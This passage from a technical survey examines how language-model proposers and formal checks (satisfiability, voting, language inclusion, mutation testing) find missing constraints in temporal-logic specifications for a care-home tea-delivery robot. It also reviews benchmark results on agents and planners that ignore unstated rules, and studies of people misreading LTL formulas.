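The first fraction measures how many of the constraints the model recognizes, and the second measures how many of those it suggests. If a proposer suggests the child rule and the fridge rule but confirms that the robot should knock only when asked, its recall is 2/3. The loss comes entirely from the second fraction, because the proposer recognizes all three rules.

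*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) comes close to measuring separately whether a model knows a constraint and whether it raises it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the car-wash question 20 times with no other instructions and never recommended driving. After each failure, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. So it seems to have known that the car must be there but not mentioned it. Jo acknowledges that the follow-up question is leading, and in some cases the model may have just been agreeing with an obvious hint.

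Supplying more facts helped less than asking the model to state the goal. When the prompt mentioned that the user's car was parked in the driveway, Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in 6 of 20 trials. When told to work through four headings (situation, task, action and result), it recommended driving in 17 of 20. In all 17, it had written under "task" that the car had to get to the car wash. In the other three, it had written about the person getting there.

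The template was much less effective inside a longer prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with the template alone. With the full prompt of an interview-coaching product, which contains the same template among more than 60 lines of other instructions, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials for one user profile and 6 of 20 for another.

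Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before reasoning. In one manual test, the model first recommended walking, then noted that the car had to be there and recommended driving. The explanation is plausible and fits the finding that RoboGuard's proposer missed more when it wrote its formulas without reasoning first. But the long prompt differed from the short one in many ways, and both of Jo's studies used one question and one family of models. A safer conclusion is that anyone who tunes a proposer's prompt should test it again inside the full system.

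Sometimes a model identifies the problem but still provides a plan. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests for help with plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres underwater or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request includes numbers that could prompt a calculation. A model passed if it identified the problem and did not provide a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate of the twelve models, at 54.8%, and GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%. Eight models passed less than 30%.

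The car-wash studies tested no Anthropic or OpenAI models released after Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which date from April 2026, so it is unclear how later ones would do. The low scores also don't show how often such failures happen in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept rewriting their requests until a strong model failed on them.

GLM-5.1 recognised the problem and provided a plan anyway on 44% of the requests. For Claude Opus 4.7 the figure was 13.5%. The researchers took such cases from four models and asked again in three ways. When they told the model what was wrong, or asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, over 90% of the new answers were correct for all four. (Telling a model the answer says little about what it knew, so the question about the bare fact is the better evidence.)

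Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but the task suppresses it. Their experiment supports this only for cases where the model had already noticed the problem. They did not ask the model again about cases where it never mentioned a problem, which are the ones that resemble a missed constraint.

Models passed less often when requests contained more numbers, which is a reason to leave unnecessary distances and costs out of a proposer's prompt. Instructing models to check first whether the task was feasible raised the pass rate. A stricter instruction, to give an explicit verdict before anything else, helped less. Wu and colleagues suspect that it led to perfunctory verdicts that didn't affect the rest of the answer.

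### Agents that nobody told

Software agents can finish a job while breaking rules that the user never mentioned. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 office and command-line tasks, such as setting directory permissions and writing a report from access logs. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, ran in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its context and carries out its tool calls. Each model attempted every version three times in each harness, for a total of 20,160 runs.

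One check tested whether the agent completed the task, and another tested whether it followed the constraints of the complete version, including any it had not seen.

| What the agent received | Completed | Kept to the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full task | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
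| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Averaged over the last two rows, unclear or missing constraints lowered completion by 2.1 percentage points and compliance by 73.0. People usually notice when they forget to state the goal, because the work doesn't get done. A forgotten constraint is harder to notice because the finished job looks just like a good one, as when the robot brings the tea but walks in unannounced.

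The 4.7% is not an estimate of common sense, because Huang and colleagues deliberately gave the agents tools for accessing protected information or acting outside the rules, then removed the sentence that forbade doing so. A careful person might guess some of these rules, such as staying away from credentials, but others may reflect a decision that only the task's author knows about.

Agents could also have asked for the missing information. They got no answers when they did, but Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of every run in which the agent asked for information with the average result of the same model and harness on the full task. When the goal was missing, this raised the share of fully successful runs from 12.5% to 36.6%. For the two constraint conditions, average compliance rose by only 4.5 points to 30.1%, so most violations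 would have remained.

This is probably because the agents rarely asked when the problem was a missing constraint. An agent with no goal can tell that it lacks something, but one with a goal and a missing rule has no obvious reason to ask. The estimate covers only the requests that agents chose to make, so it doesn't show what would happen if the harness required them to ask about permissions before acting.

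A fairer test of common sense would hide only constraints that the agent could discover. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) presents 205 such scenarios, set on a phone that another language model simulates. In one, the user wants to share a colleague's earbuds, one each, to listen to a podcast. An agent that only connects the earbuds has done what the user asked, but the audio is in stereo and the balance is far to the right. To satisfy both listeners, the agent has to check the settings, switch to mono and centre the balance. Other scenarios involve deleting files that have no backup, or forwarding an email thread with internal comments about prices.

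The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios and met an average of 72.7% of the requirements per scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 met every requirement in 39.5% of the scenarios, and the best open-weight model did so in 27.3%. GPT-5.2-pro did about equally well on all four kinds of scenario, at 42% for accessibility, 48% for both irreversible actions and privacy, and 51% for unstated goals.

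These scores depend on how Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose the scenarios. They kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. Two other experts also had to agree that users generally expect the hidden requirement and that an agent could discover it. The agents could not ask the user anything.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful attempts and found that agents often acted on what they could see at the start, without checking the calendar or the accessibility settings. This failure differs from both lacking a rule and having one but not raising it. A proposer that would normally warn about hot drinks near children may not suggest the child rule because it never checked who was in the corridor. The agents also changed settings without considering whether to change them back, which is similar to omitting the fridge rule.

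### Dangers left out of a planning problem

The test closest to the tea order is DESPITE, a set of 12,279 robot planning tasks in PDDL. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents it. Each task has hidden dangers, written as conditional effects of actions. For example, putting a knife on a table is dangerous if a child is near the table. The model receives the domain, the goal and the facts of the scene, including the child, but not the rule that makes the placement dangerous. An ordinary program then checks whether the model's plan works and whether any step triggers a danger.

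Zhang and colleagues ran 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner, failing to produce a working plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but just over 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest, but nearly one in five of its working plans still triggered a danger, as did more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

The researchers also measured how often a model avoided the danger, whether or not its plan worked. Among 18 open models with between 3 and 671 billion parameters, the share of working plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but the share that avoided the danger ranged only from 38% to 57%. The share of plans that were both working and safe was close to the product of the two:

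$$\text{safe and working} \approx \text{working} \times \text{avoided the danger}$$

Larger open models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked. Three proprietary reasoning models from OpenAI and Google avoided the danger in 71% to 81% of tasks. Open reasoning models and other proprietary models did no better than the rest.

Avoiding a danger is weaker evidence that a model recognized it than naming the danger. A model may put the knife in the drawer without taking the child into account, for example because it usually puts knives there. Llama-3.2-3B almost never produced a working plan but still avoided the danger 41% of the time, so part of the 38% to 57% may be luck. If so, these models' recall on hidden dangers would be lower than the figures suggest.

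Social dangers were harder for models to avoid than physical ones, although the plans for them were shorter. Zhang and colleagues ran seven models on all 12,279 tasks and grouped the tasks by how many models failed to avoid the danger. Tasks that risked a breach of privacy or social norms made up 15.7% of the easiest group and 42.5% of the hardest. In one example, a delivery robot interrupts a church service instead of waiting. NormAct's planners likewise tended to break unstated norms.

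Models also did worse when the safe plan needed more steps than the dangerous one, as it does under the knocking rule. When the researchers added irrelevant actions to the domain, the rate at which models avoided the danger fell by 17.3%.

### Models asked outright

Most of these tests give a model a task and check whether it respects an unstated constraint. A proposer's job is easier in that it is explicitly asked what is missing, so it doesn't have to notice by itself that the question matters, and it can't recognise a problem and then go ahead anyway. Its job is also harder, because it doesn't get two labelled options to choose between or a leading question about how the car will get washed.

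Li and colleagues came closest to testing this. They told four models to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering. On the 100 pairs, this did not help any of them tell the two versions of a scenario apart. GPT-5.4 became 0.4 percentage points better at acting on constraints that applied, but 4.9 points more likely to apply one that didn't. Prompt wording can also produce spurious constraints. A prompt telling the models to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable made DeepSeek R1 apply absent constraints 31 points more often, with almost no change where the constraint was real.

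The listing instruction had mixed results on an earlier, less controlled set of 500 prompts. The share of hidden-constraint questions answered correctly in all ten attempts rose from 71.8% to 82.4% for GPT-5.4 but fell from 66.9% to 57.0% for Llama 4 Scout. These experiments scored the final choice rather than the list, so a model that wrote "the car must be at the car wash" and then recommended walking would count as a failure, even though it had suggested the missing constraint, as a proposer should.

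*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language for rules that a program enforces while an agent runs, and reported that rules written by OpenAI's o1 for embodied agents had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. By comparison, GPT-4o found nearly all of the listed constraints in Brunke and colleagues' filter once a program asked about each possibility separately. It would therefore have endorsed most of the constraints it missed in a single open request. But the program could ask only because it had a fixed list of relations to go through, and no such list exists for everything a considerate carer would do.

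A direct test would give a proposer the order `F delivered` and a description of the care home, ask which constraints are missing, and compare its answer with a list that residents and staff wrote beforehand. Repeating the test with no child in the building would show whether the model proposes the child rule only when a child is present. The experimenter could then ask about each missed constraint by name, mixed with decoys such as whether the robot should bow before putting the cup down, so that a model that agrees to everything gets no credit. None of the studies above did all of this, so it is still unclear how often a proposer misses a constraint because it lacks the relevant knowledge, and how often it has the knowledge but does not raise the constraint.

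## Automated checks on a suggested constraint

Suppose a proposer states in English the rule that the critic's loop missed: "The robot should knock before it enters room 12." A language model translates the sentence into a clause c, and the author considers adding c to φ, the specification so far. The planner will enforce c whether or not it is correct, so c is worth checking first, and ordinary programs can do much of the checking.

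| Check | What the program looks for | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | a breach of LTL's grammar | a missing bracket, an invented operator |
| Known propositions | a name that the domain lacks | `knock_on_door` where the domain has `knocked` |
| Agreement | other translations of the sentence that mean something else | an unstable translation |
| Satisfiability | a trace that satisfies φ ∧ c | a contradiction, if there is no such trace |
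| Triviality | a trace that violates c | a clause that forbids nothing, if there is no such trace |
| Redundancy | a trace that satisfies φ and violates c | a clause that φ already implies, if there is no such trace |
| Plan existence | a trace that satisfies φ ∧ c and that the robot can produce | a clause that blocks every plan, if there is no such trace |

### Formulas that parse but mean something else

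A parser rejects `¬enter W (knocked` because a bracket is missing. A second program rejects any clause containing a name that the domain lacks. Repairing an unknown name can introduce errors. Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, have a language model replace it with the most similar name on a list. In their driving example, this correctly changed `go_straight_500m` to `straight_500m`, but kept `left_turn_Oak_St` in a formula that a rule about `left_turn` was supposed to govern, and a program treats those two names as unrelated facts. In a domain with `door_open` but no `knocked`, replacing `knocked` with the most similar name might produce `¬enter W door_open`, which passes both checks but has nothing to do with knocking.

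Strong models now rarely fail the parsing check. In the first of three tests in *SENTINEL*, models translated English safety requirements for a simulated home into LTL, and neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 made any syntax errors. A program then compared each formula with a reference formula, built from human-written templates, by searching for a trace that satisfies one and violates the other. It found such a trace for 28.4% of GPT-5.5's formulas and 23.4% of Claude's.

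Translation accuracy depended heavily on the type of rule. GPT-5, an older model, correctly translated 99.3% of rules about order, such as turning the oven off at some point after turning it on, but only 36.7% of rules that forbid a state. Prohibitions that apply only under a condition were much harder to translate than unconditional ones. The child rule is a conditional prohibition, and the knocking and fridge rules are about order.

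Some mismatches may be due to the reference formulas. For example, one requirement is that an unplugged appliance must be off until it is plugged in again. The reference formula uses `U`, so it also requires that the appliance eventually be plugged back in. A model that wrote `W`, which seems closer to the English, would be marked wrong.

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) measures how a one-sentence constraint affects planning by language models. It adds a constraint to each of 100 block-stacking problems and 100 problems about finding a coin in a house, such as having to move the yellow block immediately after moving the red one. The models either planned directly or wrote the problem in a formal language for a solver. Adding the constraint often halved the share of correct plans, and even for the strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash,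 the share fell by around 30%.

This result reflects more than mistranslation, because the models had to formalise the whole problem, and those that planned directly also got worse. When models could revise their output up to three times using error messages, most remaining errors were errors of meaning, such as a missing predicate. Models did worse with PDDL3, which has a field for constraints, than with ordinary PDDL because they made more syntax errors in it. Huang and colleagues suspect that models have seen too little PDDL3 in training.

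### Agreement among several translations

If a model translates the same sentence several times and the results disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Wu, Xiong and colleagues, in *SELP*, use this to choose a translation:

1. A language model explains and paraphrases the command in 20 different ways.
2. A smaller model, trained to write LTL, produces 10 formulas from each paraphrase.
3. A program sorts the 200 formulas into groups that are logically equivalent, meaning that exactly the same traces satisfy them.
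4. SELP keeps a formula from the largest group.

Grouping by meaning matters because a model can write the same rule in different ways. Suppose ten translations of the knocking sentence come out as follows:

| Formula | Times | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| `¬enter W knocked` | 3 | no entry before a knock |
| `(¬enter U knocked) ∨ G ¬enter` | 2 | the same |
| `¬enter U knocked` | 4 | no entry before a knock, and there must be a knock |
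| `G(enter → F knocked)` | 1 | a knock at the moment of entry or later |

The third formula is the most common if the program compares only the text. If the program compares meanings, it counts the first two formulas as one, which wins by five votes to four.

Voting raised the accuracy of the translations from 88.4% to 98.0% on commands for a drone and from 87.4% to 95.2% on commands for a robot arm. Wu and colleagues explain that a model that is right more than half the time becomes very reliable after a majority vote. If each translation is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that most of n translations are right is

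$$\sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If five translations are independent and each is correct with probability p, the majority is correct 94% of the time for p = 0.8, but only 32% for p = 0.4. So if a model usually misreads a sentence, voting is more likely to select the misreading than a single translation is to contain it, unless the wrong translations differ enough to split the vote.

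If each translation independently had an 88.4% chance of being right, a vote among 200 of them would almost never pick a wrong formula. Yet the vote picked a wrong formula for 2% of the drone commands and 4.8% of the robot arm commands, probably because the model kept misreading those commands in the same way.

The test commands were also paraphrases of existing formulas, so each had one correct translation. "Knock before it enters" leaves open whether one knock covers the whole day, and the vote would select whichever reading is more common among the translations. A large second group is a sign that the sentence is ambiguous, so showing that group to the author would be more useful than discarding it. Agreement also doesn't show whether the sentence was a good suggestion, since two hundred translations of "the robot should bow before it enters" could all agree.

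### Contradictions and clauses that forbid nothing

The next three checks all rely on one procedure. A program converts a formula into an automaton and searches it for an accepting run. If it finds none, no trace satisfies the formula, and the formula is *unsatisfiable*. The clause c then

- contradicts the specification if φ ∧ c is unsatisfiable;
- is trivially true if ¬c is unsatisfiable;
- already follows from the specification if φ ∧ ¬c is unsatisfiable.

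To get a contradiction, suppose the proposer adds an exception to its sentence: "The robot should knock before it enters, but it may enter without knocking in an emergency." A careless translation is

`G(enter → knocked) ∧ F(emergency ∧ enter ∧ ¬knocked)`

The first half requires a knock before every entry, and the second requires an entry without one, so the program finds no trace that satisfies both. The translator has turned "may" into "must at some point". Moving the exception into the condition, as in `G((enter ∧ ¬emergency) → knocked)`, removes the contradiction.

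A trivially true clause is more dangerous because nothing visibly goes wrong. For example, `F knocked ∨ G ¬knocked` looks like a rule about knocking, but it holds whether or not the robot ever knocks. Its negation is unsatisfiable, so the check catches it. Without the check, the author might accept the clause and stop looking for a real constraint on knocking.

Some clauses pass this check and still forbid nothing in practice. For example, the knocking rule has no effect if `knocked` is still true from earlier in the day when the robot starts its order. This can't be seen from the formula alone, but a planner can detect it by searching for a plan that violates the clause and finding none.

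The redundancy check saves the author from reading suggestions that the specification already implies. Once the specification contains `¬enter W knocked`, the suggestion to knock before entering at night, `¬(enter ∧ night) W knocked`, adds nothing, since any trace that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Equivalent phrasings of the knocking rule are redundant for the same reason.

### A clause that blocks every plan

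Suppose the proposer suggests that the robot wait for an answer, and the translation is `¬enter W answered`. The clause parses, contradicts nothing, isn't trivial and doesn't follow from the other clauses. But the resident of room 12 is asleep, and the domain has no action by which the robot could bring about an answer. Delivering the tea requires entering, so there is no plan:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(F\,\text{delivered} \wedge (\neg\text{enter}\ W\ \text{answered})) = \varnothing$$

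To find this out, a program has to search the robot's possible states and the automaton's states together. SELP runs a version that needs less computation while a language model is planning. Before accepting each step, it checks whether the automaton can still reach an accepting state, and if not, it sets the probability of that step to zero. This raised the share of plans that obeyed their constraints from 80.8% to 95.2% for the drone and from 69.6% to 93.6% for the robot arm. But this version would not flag the clause about waiting for an answer, because the automaton contains no information about what the robot can do and treats an answer as always possible.

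"No plan exists" can also be the right result. One of Huang and colleagues' constraints forbids stacks taller than one block, in a problem whose goal is to reverse a stack of two. A system that treated every missing plan as a translation error would keep changing the correct formula until it allowed a plan that breaks the constraint.

If a search for a plan runs out of time, a plan may still exist. Wu and colleagues' exhaustive search, limited to 300 seconds, failed on 15% of the drone tasks and 26% of the robot arm tasks. Their tasks had at most five constraints each, but the automata for the drone tasks averaged 354 states and more than 21,000 transitions.

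A plan that satisfies every clause can still go wrong when the robot carries it out. *SENTINEL* checks plans in its second test and executions in its third. Given the constraints as formulas, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote plans that broke none of them in 89.9% and 91.9% of cases. In the execution test, only 67.3% and 55.0% of runs were safe. The two tests used different simulators and partly different tasks, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of execution, but the paper's explanations are plausible. The models sent the robot to coordinates that led it along unsafe paths, and the low-level controllers had no safety checks of their own. A plan to carry tea through the dining room might look fine room by room and still bring the cup within a few centimetres of someone's shoulder.

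The execution test runs each task five times, merges the runs into a tree and checks the constraints on every branch. The program returns any branch that violates a constraint as a counterexample. Feeding these counterexamples back to Claude Opus 4.7 for up to three rounds raised the share of safe runs by 10.8 percentage points, about twice the gain from a second model's comments. The researchers claim only that the test detects violations, not that it rules them out, since five runs may not include a dangerous one.

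### Checking against a list of restrictions

Some organisations will already have a list of restrictions in LTL, such as a care home's rules on hot drinks. A program can then check whether a new specification respects all of them, which computer scientists call *language inclusion*. If ψ₁ to ψₙ are the restrictions and L(φ) is the set of all traces that satisfy φ, the condition is

$$L(\varphi) \subseteq L(\psi_1) \cap \dots \cap L(\psi_n)$$

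This is the redundancy check with the roles reversed, since each restriction has to follow from the specification. If the list contains only the child rule, `F delivered` fails the check, with a counterexample trace in which the robot carries the hot tea past the child and then delivers it.

Li and colleagues' AutoSafeLTL uses such counterexamples to rewrite formulas. One model translates a driving instruction into LTL, and a program runs the inclusion check. If the check fails, a second model explains the counterexample and the first revises the formula. This repeats up to 25 times. Before the checks, 98% of the formulas for 50 driving instructions violated the restriction, and none of the final formulas did.

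The rate is 0% because the system outputs a formula only if it passes the check. It produced one for 36 of the 50 instructions, and the list contained only one restriction. Removing either of two supporting models left the rate at 0%, but the system then produced formulas for only about 5% of the instructions.

The formulas that pass are not necessarily good ones. Li and colleagues print an example in which the instruction begins by telling the driver to go straight for 200 metres. The first formula required this with `F straight_200m`. The repaired one has `F straight_200m ∨ G ¬straight_200m` instead, which is the same kind of trivially true clause as the one about knocking, so that part of the task has disappeared. The restriction itself is also strange. As printed, it simplifies to

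`F(right_turn ∧ straight_500m ∧ ¬left_turn) ∨ G(straight_1km ∧ arrive_destination)`

The second half would require the car to be arriving at its destination in every state of the trace. The repaired formula as printed guarantees neither half, so it should have failed the check, unless one of the two is misprinted.

The conjunction φ ∧ ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ψₙ also always passes the inclusion check, without any rewriting. An unsatisfiable specification passes too, because the empty set is a subset of every set. The check is therefore useful only together with the checks for contradictions and for plans.

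Most importantly, the result covers only restrictions already on the list, just as RoboGuard's theorem gives a guarantee only relative to the formulas someone supplied. Li and colleagues state that they assume the restrictions as given. If the care home's list has the child rule but not the knocking rule, a specification that lets the robot walk in unannounced passes with a violation rate of 0%. *SENTINEL* depends on its templates in the same way. The printed templates include a rule about hot liquid, but it forbids drinking the liquid, not carrying it past people.

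### Mutation testing

Software engineers face a similar problem when they write specifications for programs. A *verifier* proves that a program meets its specification, but a weak specification is easy to meet. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a Java method whose entire specification is `ensures true`, which the verifier would accept for any method.

In their study, verifiers accepted 14,936 specifications from language models and two older tools, and 22.7% of these placed no condition on the method's result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* that when a model sees a faulty program along with the requirement, it sometimes writes a specification that passes because it is too weak to expose the fault or copies it. A model that sees the robot's own plan before suggesting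 constraints may likewise miss or copy the plan's faults.

Mutation testing looks for gaps in a specification. A program generates *mutants*, which are copies of the specified method that each contain one small deliberate fault. If a mutant still meets the specification, the specification does not rule out that fault. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) measures completeness as the share of mutants that fail verification. In a small comparison with human judgement, specifications that people judged complete averaged 0.91 on this measure, and those judged incomplete averaged 0.77.

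Misu and colleagues work through a method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged, with 33 mutants:

| Specification | Share of mutants that failed |
|---|---|
| empty (`ensures true`) | 0.09 |
| written by a language model, covers only lowercase letters and says only that the result is some capital | 0.36 |
| exact, with a condition for every case | 0.94 |

The verifier accepts all three specifications, while the mutation scores rank them correctly. The empty specification should score 0 and scores 0.09 only because the verifier failed to prove an unrelated property of some mutated code. The exact specification can't reach 1.0 because two of the mutants behave just like the original.

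Spec-Harness tests a specification by changing outputs instead of code. It takes inputs with known correct outputs, replaces each output with up to five wrong values, and uses the verifier to prove whether the specification rejects them. It also checks that the specification accepts the correct outputs. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications passed at least three quarters of both kinds of check.

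Coding agents can use these scores to improve their specifications. When Codex had the scores, the share of methods for which it wrote an adequate specification, judged by tests it had not seen, rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on another. Gains for two other agents were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

### What a mutant would be for a robot

A robot's task has no reference program to alter, but a tool could make small changes to a trace that the author accepts and check each altered trace against the specification. Suppose the specification has the clauses from the critic's loop, and the author accepts a trace in which the robot closes the fridge, goes through the dining room, knocks, enters room 12 and puts the cup down.

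| Mutant | Result |
|---|---|
| leaves the fridge open | the fridge rule rejects it |
| takes the main corridor, past the child | the child rule rejects it |
| never puts the cup down | `F delivered` rejects it |
| doesn't knock | survives |
| knocks after entering | survives |
| knocks twice | survives |

The fourth and fifth rows show that the knocking rule is missing, although nobody had listed it. Adding `¬enter W knocked` would reject both. No other check comes as close to finding a missing clause.

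The sixth row shows why the method is harder to use here than for programs. If a function should return 7 and a mutant returns 8, the mutant is wrong. But most small changes to a robot's behaviour are harmless, so somebody has to decide which surviving mutants matter. This would be manageable for omissions and changes of order, since a five-step plan allows only five deletions and four swaps of neighbouring steps. With 40 possible actions, however, there are 240 ways to insert an extra step.

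The starting trace also limits what the mutants can show. If the author accepted a trace without a knock, there is no knock to delete. Inserting one would produce a trace that also satisfies the specification, and the author would have to realise from it that knocking should be compulsory. Without a proposition for knocking, the program can't distinguish the altered trace from the original.

Changing the robot's steps won't test the child rule if the scene has no child in the building. Misu and colleagues similarly warn that their scores can't reveal a wrong clause about a branch of the program that no test reaches. Spec-Harness also does not cover *frame conditions*, which state what a method must leave unchanged, much as Weld and Etzioni's *restore* does for an agent.

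### Two homes with one specification

Suppose two care homes have the same floor plan, robot, domain and list of restrictions, and both use `F delivered` with the child rule and the fridge rule. Residents of the first home insist that the robot knock, while residents of the second have told the staff that they find knocking a nuisance. The specification therefore has a missed constraint only in the first home.

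Every formal check above, from parsing to language inclusion, takes as input a formula and something else that people or programs have already written down. These inputs are the same in both homes, so each check must return the same result in both, and any conclusion about whether the specification is complete would be wrong in one of them. A faster solver or a larger search wouldn't change this, because the input doesn't include the difference between the homes.

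Mutation testing can avoid this problem only to the extent that the people concerned supply the accepted trace or judge the surviving mutants. Residents of the first home would reject the mutant that enters without knocking, while residents of the second would prefer it. A second model could also judge the mutant, but it would have to give the same answer for both homes unless someone told it which home was involved.

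## Human review of suggested constraints

The two care homes that share a specification differ only in what their residents want, so someone who knows the residents has to review the suggested constraints. The reviewer accepts or rejects each suggestion to remove spurious constraints, and also has to notice any constraints missing from the list.

Let A be the set of traces that the author would accept. A clause c is safe to add if it forbids none of them, and a specification φ is complete if it allows nothing else:

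$$A \subseteq \mathrm{Tr}(c) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Tr}(\varphi) \subseteq A$$

The first condition is easier to check because the clause narrows down which traces the reviewer has to consider. For the knocking rule, the reviewer asks whether any entry without a knock would be acceptable. An author who never thought about knocking can answer that, although it takes some imagination to think of a carer who hears a fall and goes straight in. For the second condition, the reviewer has to consider everything the specification allows, with no hint about which traces are bad. A robot satisfies `F delivered` even if it walks in unannounced, arrives at three in the morning or leaves the cup out of the resident's reach.

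### Misreading a formula

If the suggestions are formulas, the reviewer also has to read them correctly. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how well people who have learned LTL understand it. They had 90 students in a university logic course write and answer questions, then gave the most revealing questions to two later classes and to 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. The formulas were short and described simple things, such as a panel with three lights.

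| Share of wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Writing a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Every group found formulas easier to read than to write, which supports the Safety Chip's use of experts to verify formulas instead of writing them. But even the researchers misread about one short formula in seven.

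About half of the 57 students misread `U` as the weaker `W` when they put formulas into English. Suppose the proposer offers `¬enter U knocked` as a standing rule for every task in the care home. The reviewer reads it as "no entry without a knock", which would be `¬enter W knocked`, and accepts it. The robot is then told to mop the corridor. It has no reason to enter room 12, but only traces that contain a knock satisfy the formula, so the planner adds one and the robot wakes the resident.

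Two other misreadings matter for this rule. Some people thought that in `p U q`, p has to stop being true when q becomes true. They would think the formula requires the robot to enter the moment it knocks, and might reject it for that reason. Others assumed a `G` that wasn't there, so they would think `¬enter W knocked` covers every visit, although it stops applying after the first knock.

### Overlooking what a specification allows

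Reading each formula correctly is not enough to notice an omission. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested something closer to the reviewer's second job. Their 62 participants saw the starting positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with a specification for the blue team's plans. It was written in signal temporal logic, which resembles LTL but adds time intervals and numerical limits. For each of 30 cases, participants chose one of three answers:

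- every plan that meets the specification wins the game for blue;
- no plan can meet the specification;
- some plans that meet the specification lose.

In a case of the third kind, the specification lacks a constraint that it needs.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, even though the researchers paid them for each correct answer. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants were right more than half the time about valid specifications, but less than half the time about those that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. An author makes the same mistake by approving `F delivered` after picturing only a robot that brings the tea politely.

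People who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants classed as familiar with the field were very confident, and equally confident whether they were right or wrong. A specialist's confidence in a specification is therefore little evidence that it is complete, although 13 people is a small group. Siu and colleagues note that these specialists rarely check specifications by hand, and suggest that training in auditing, where people look for ways to break rules, might help more.

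The game was new to everyone, whereas a carer knows a great deal about bringing tea. This knowledge could help the carer notice omissions or make them harder to see. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language, tended to fall back on everyday reasoning when a formula referred to real things. Someone who assumes that one knocks on every visit may read that requirement into a formula that lacks it.

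Researchers had rarely checked whether people can use formal specifications in this way. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable to humans, and none had tested the claim on people other than its authors. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*, a 2024 follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues again found the logic hard for people who validate systems.

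### Four ways to show a suggestion

A tool could present the knocking rule to a reviewer in at least four ways.

| Presentation | What the reviewer sees | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | `¬enter W knocked` | trained readers misread 15% to 24% of short formulas |
| Plain sentence | "The robot does not enter room 12 until it has knocked." | preferred to formulas, but no measurable gain in accuracy |
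| Forbidden trace | The robot opens the door of room 12 without knocking, goes in and puts the cup down. | none in these studies |
| Two plans | One plan with a knock and one without, and the question "Which do you want?" | none in these studies |

In an experiment, Siu and colleagues presented some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty.

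An English explanation can also misrepresent the formula. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) discusses a tool that draws a formula as a timeline. It also has models explain each formula briefly and link its parts to parts of the original requirement. The links could help a reviewer find a phrase that has no counterpart in the formula. But a model that used `U` for "no entry without a knock" may well explain the formula in those words, even though `U` also requires that a knock eventually happen. A program that turns formulas into English by fixed rules would avoid this, but its sentences would be clumsier.

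A reviewer can understand a forbidden trace without knowing logic, and the redundancy check in the previous section already produces one. But a single trace can mislead. `G ¬enter`, which keeps the robot out of room 12 forever, also forbids the unannounced entry, so a reviewer who saw only that trace might accept the clause. The tool should also show an ordinary delivery and whether the clause allows it.

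Traces can also reveal which of several readings of a requirement its author meant. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) converts rival translations of a requirement into automata and uses them to describe the traces on which the translations disagree. For the knocking rule, one such trace would have a robot knock and enter at noon, then enter again at three without knocking. The author only has to say whether that is acceptable. *NeuroSTAR*'s formulas met a necessary condition for correctness for 89 of 106 traffic laws, but this result concerns translation and doesn't show that people judge traces better than formulas.

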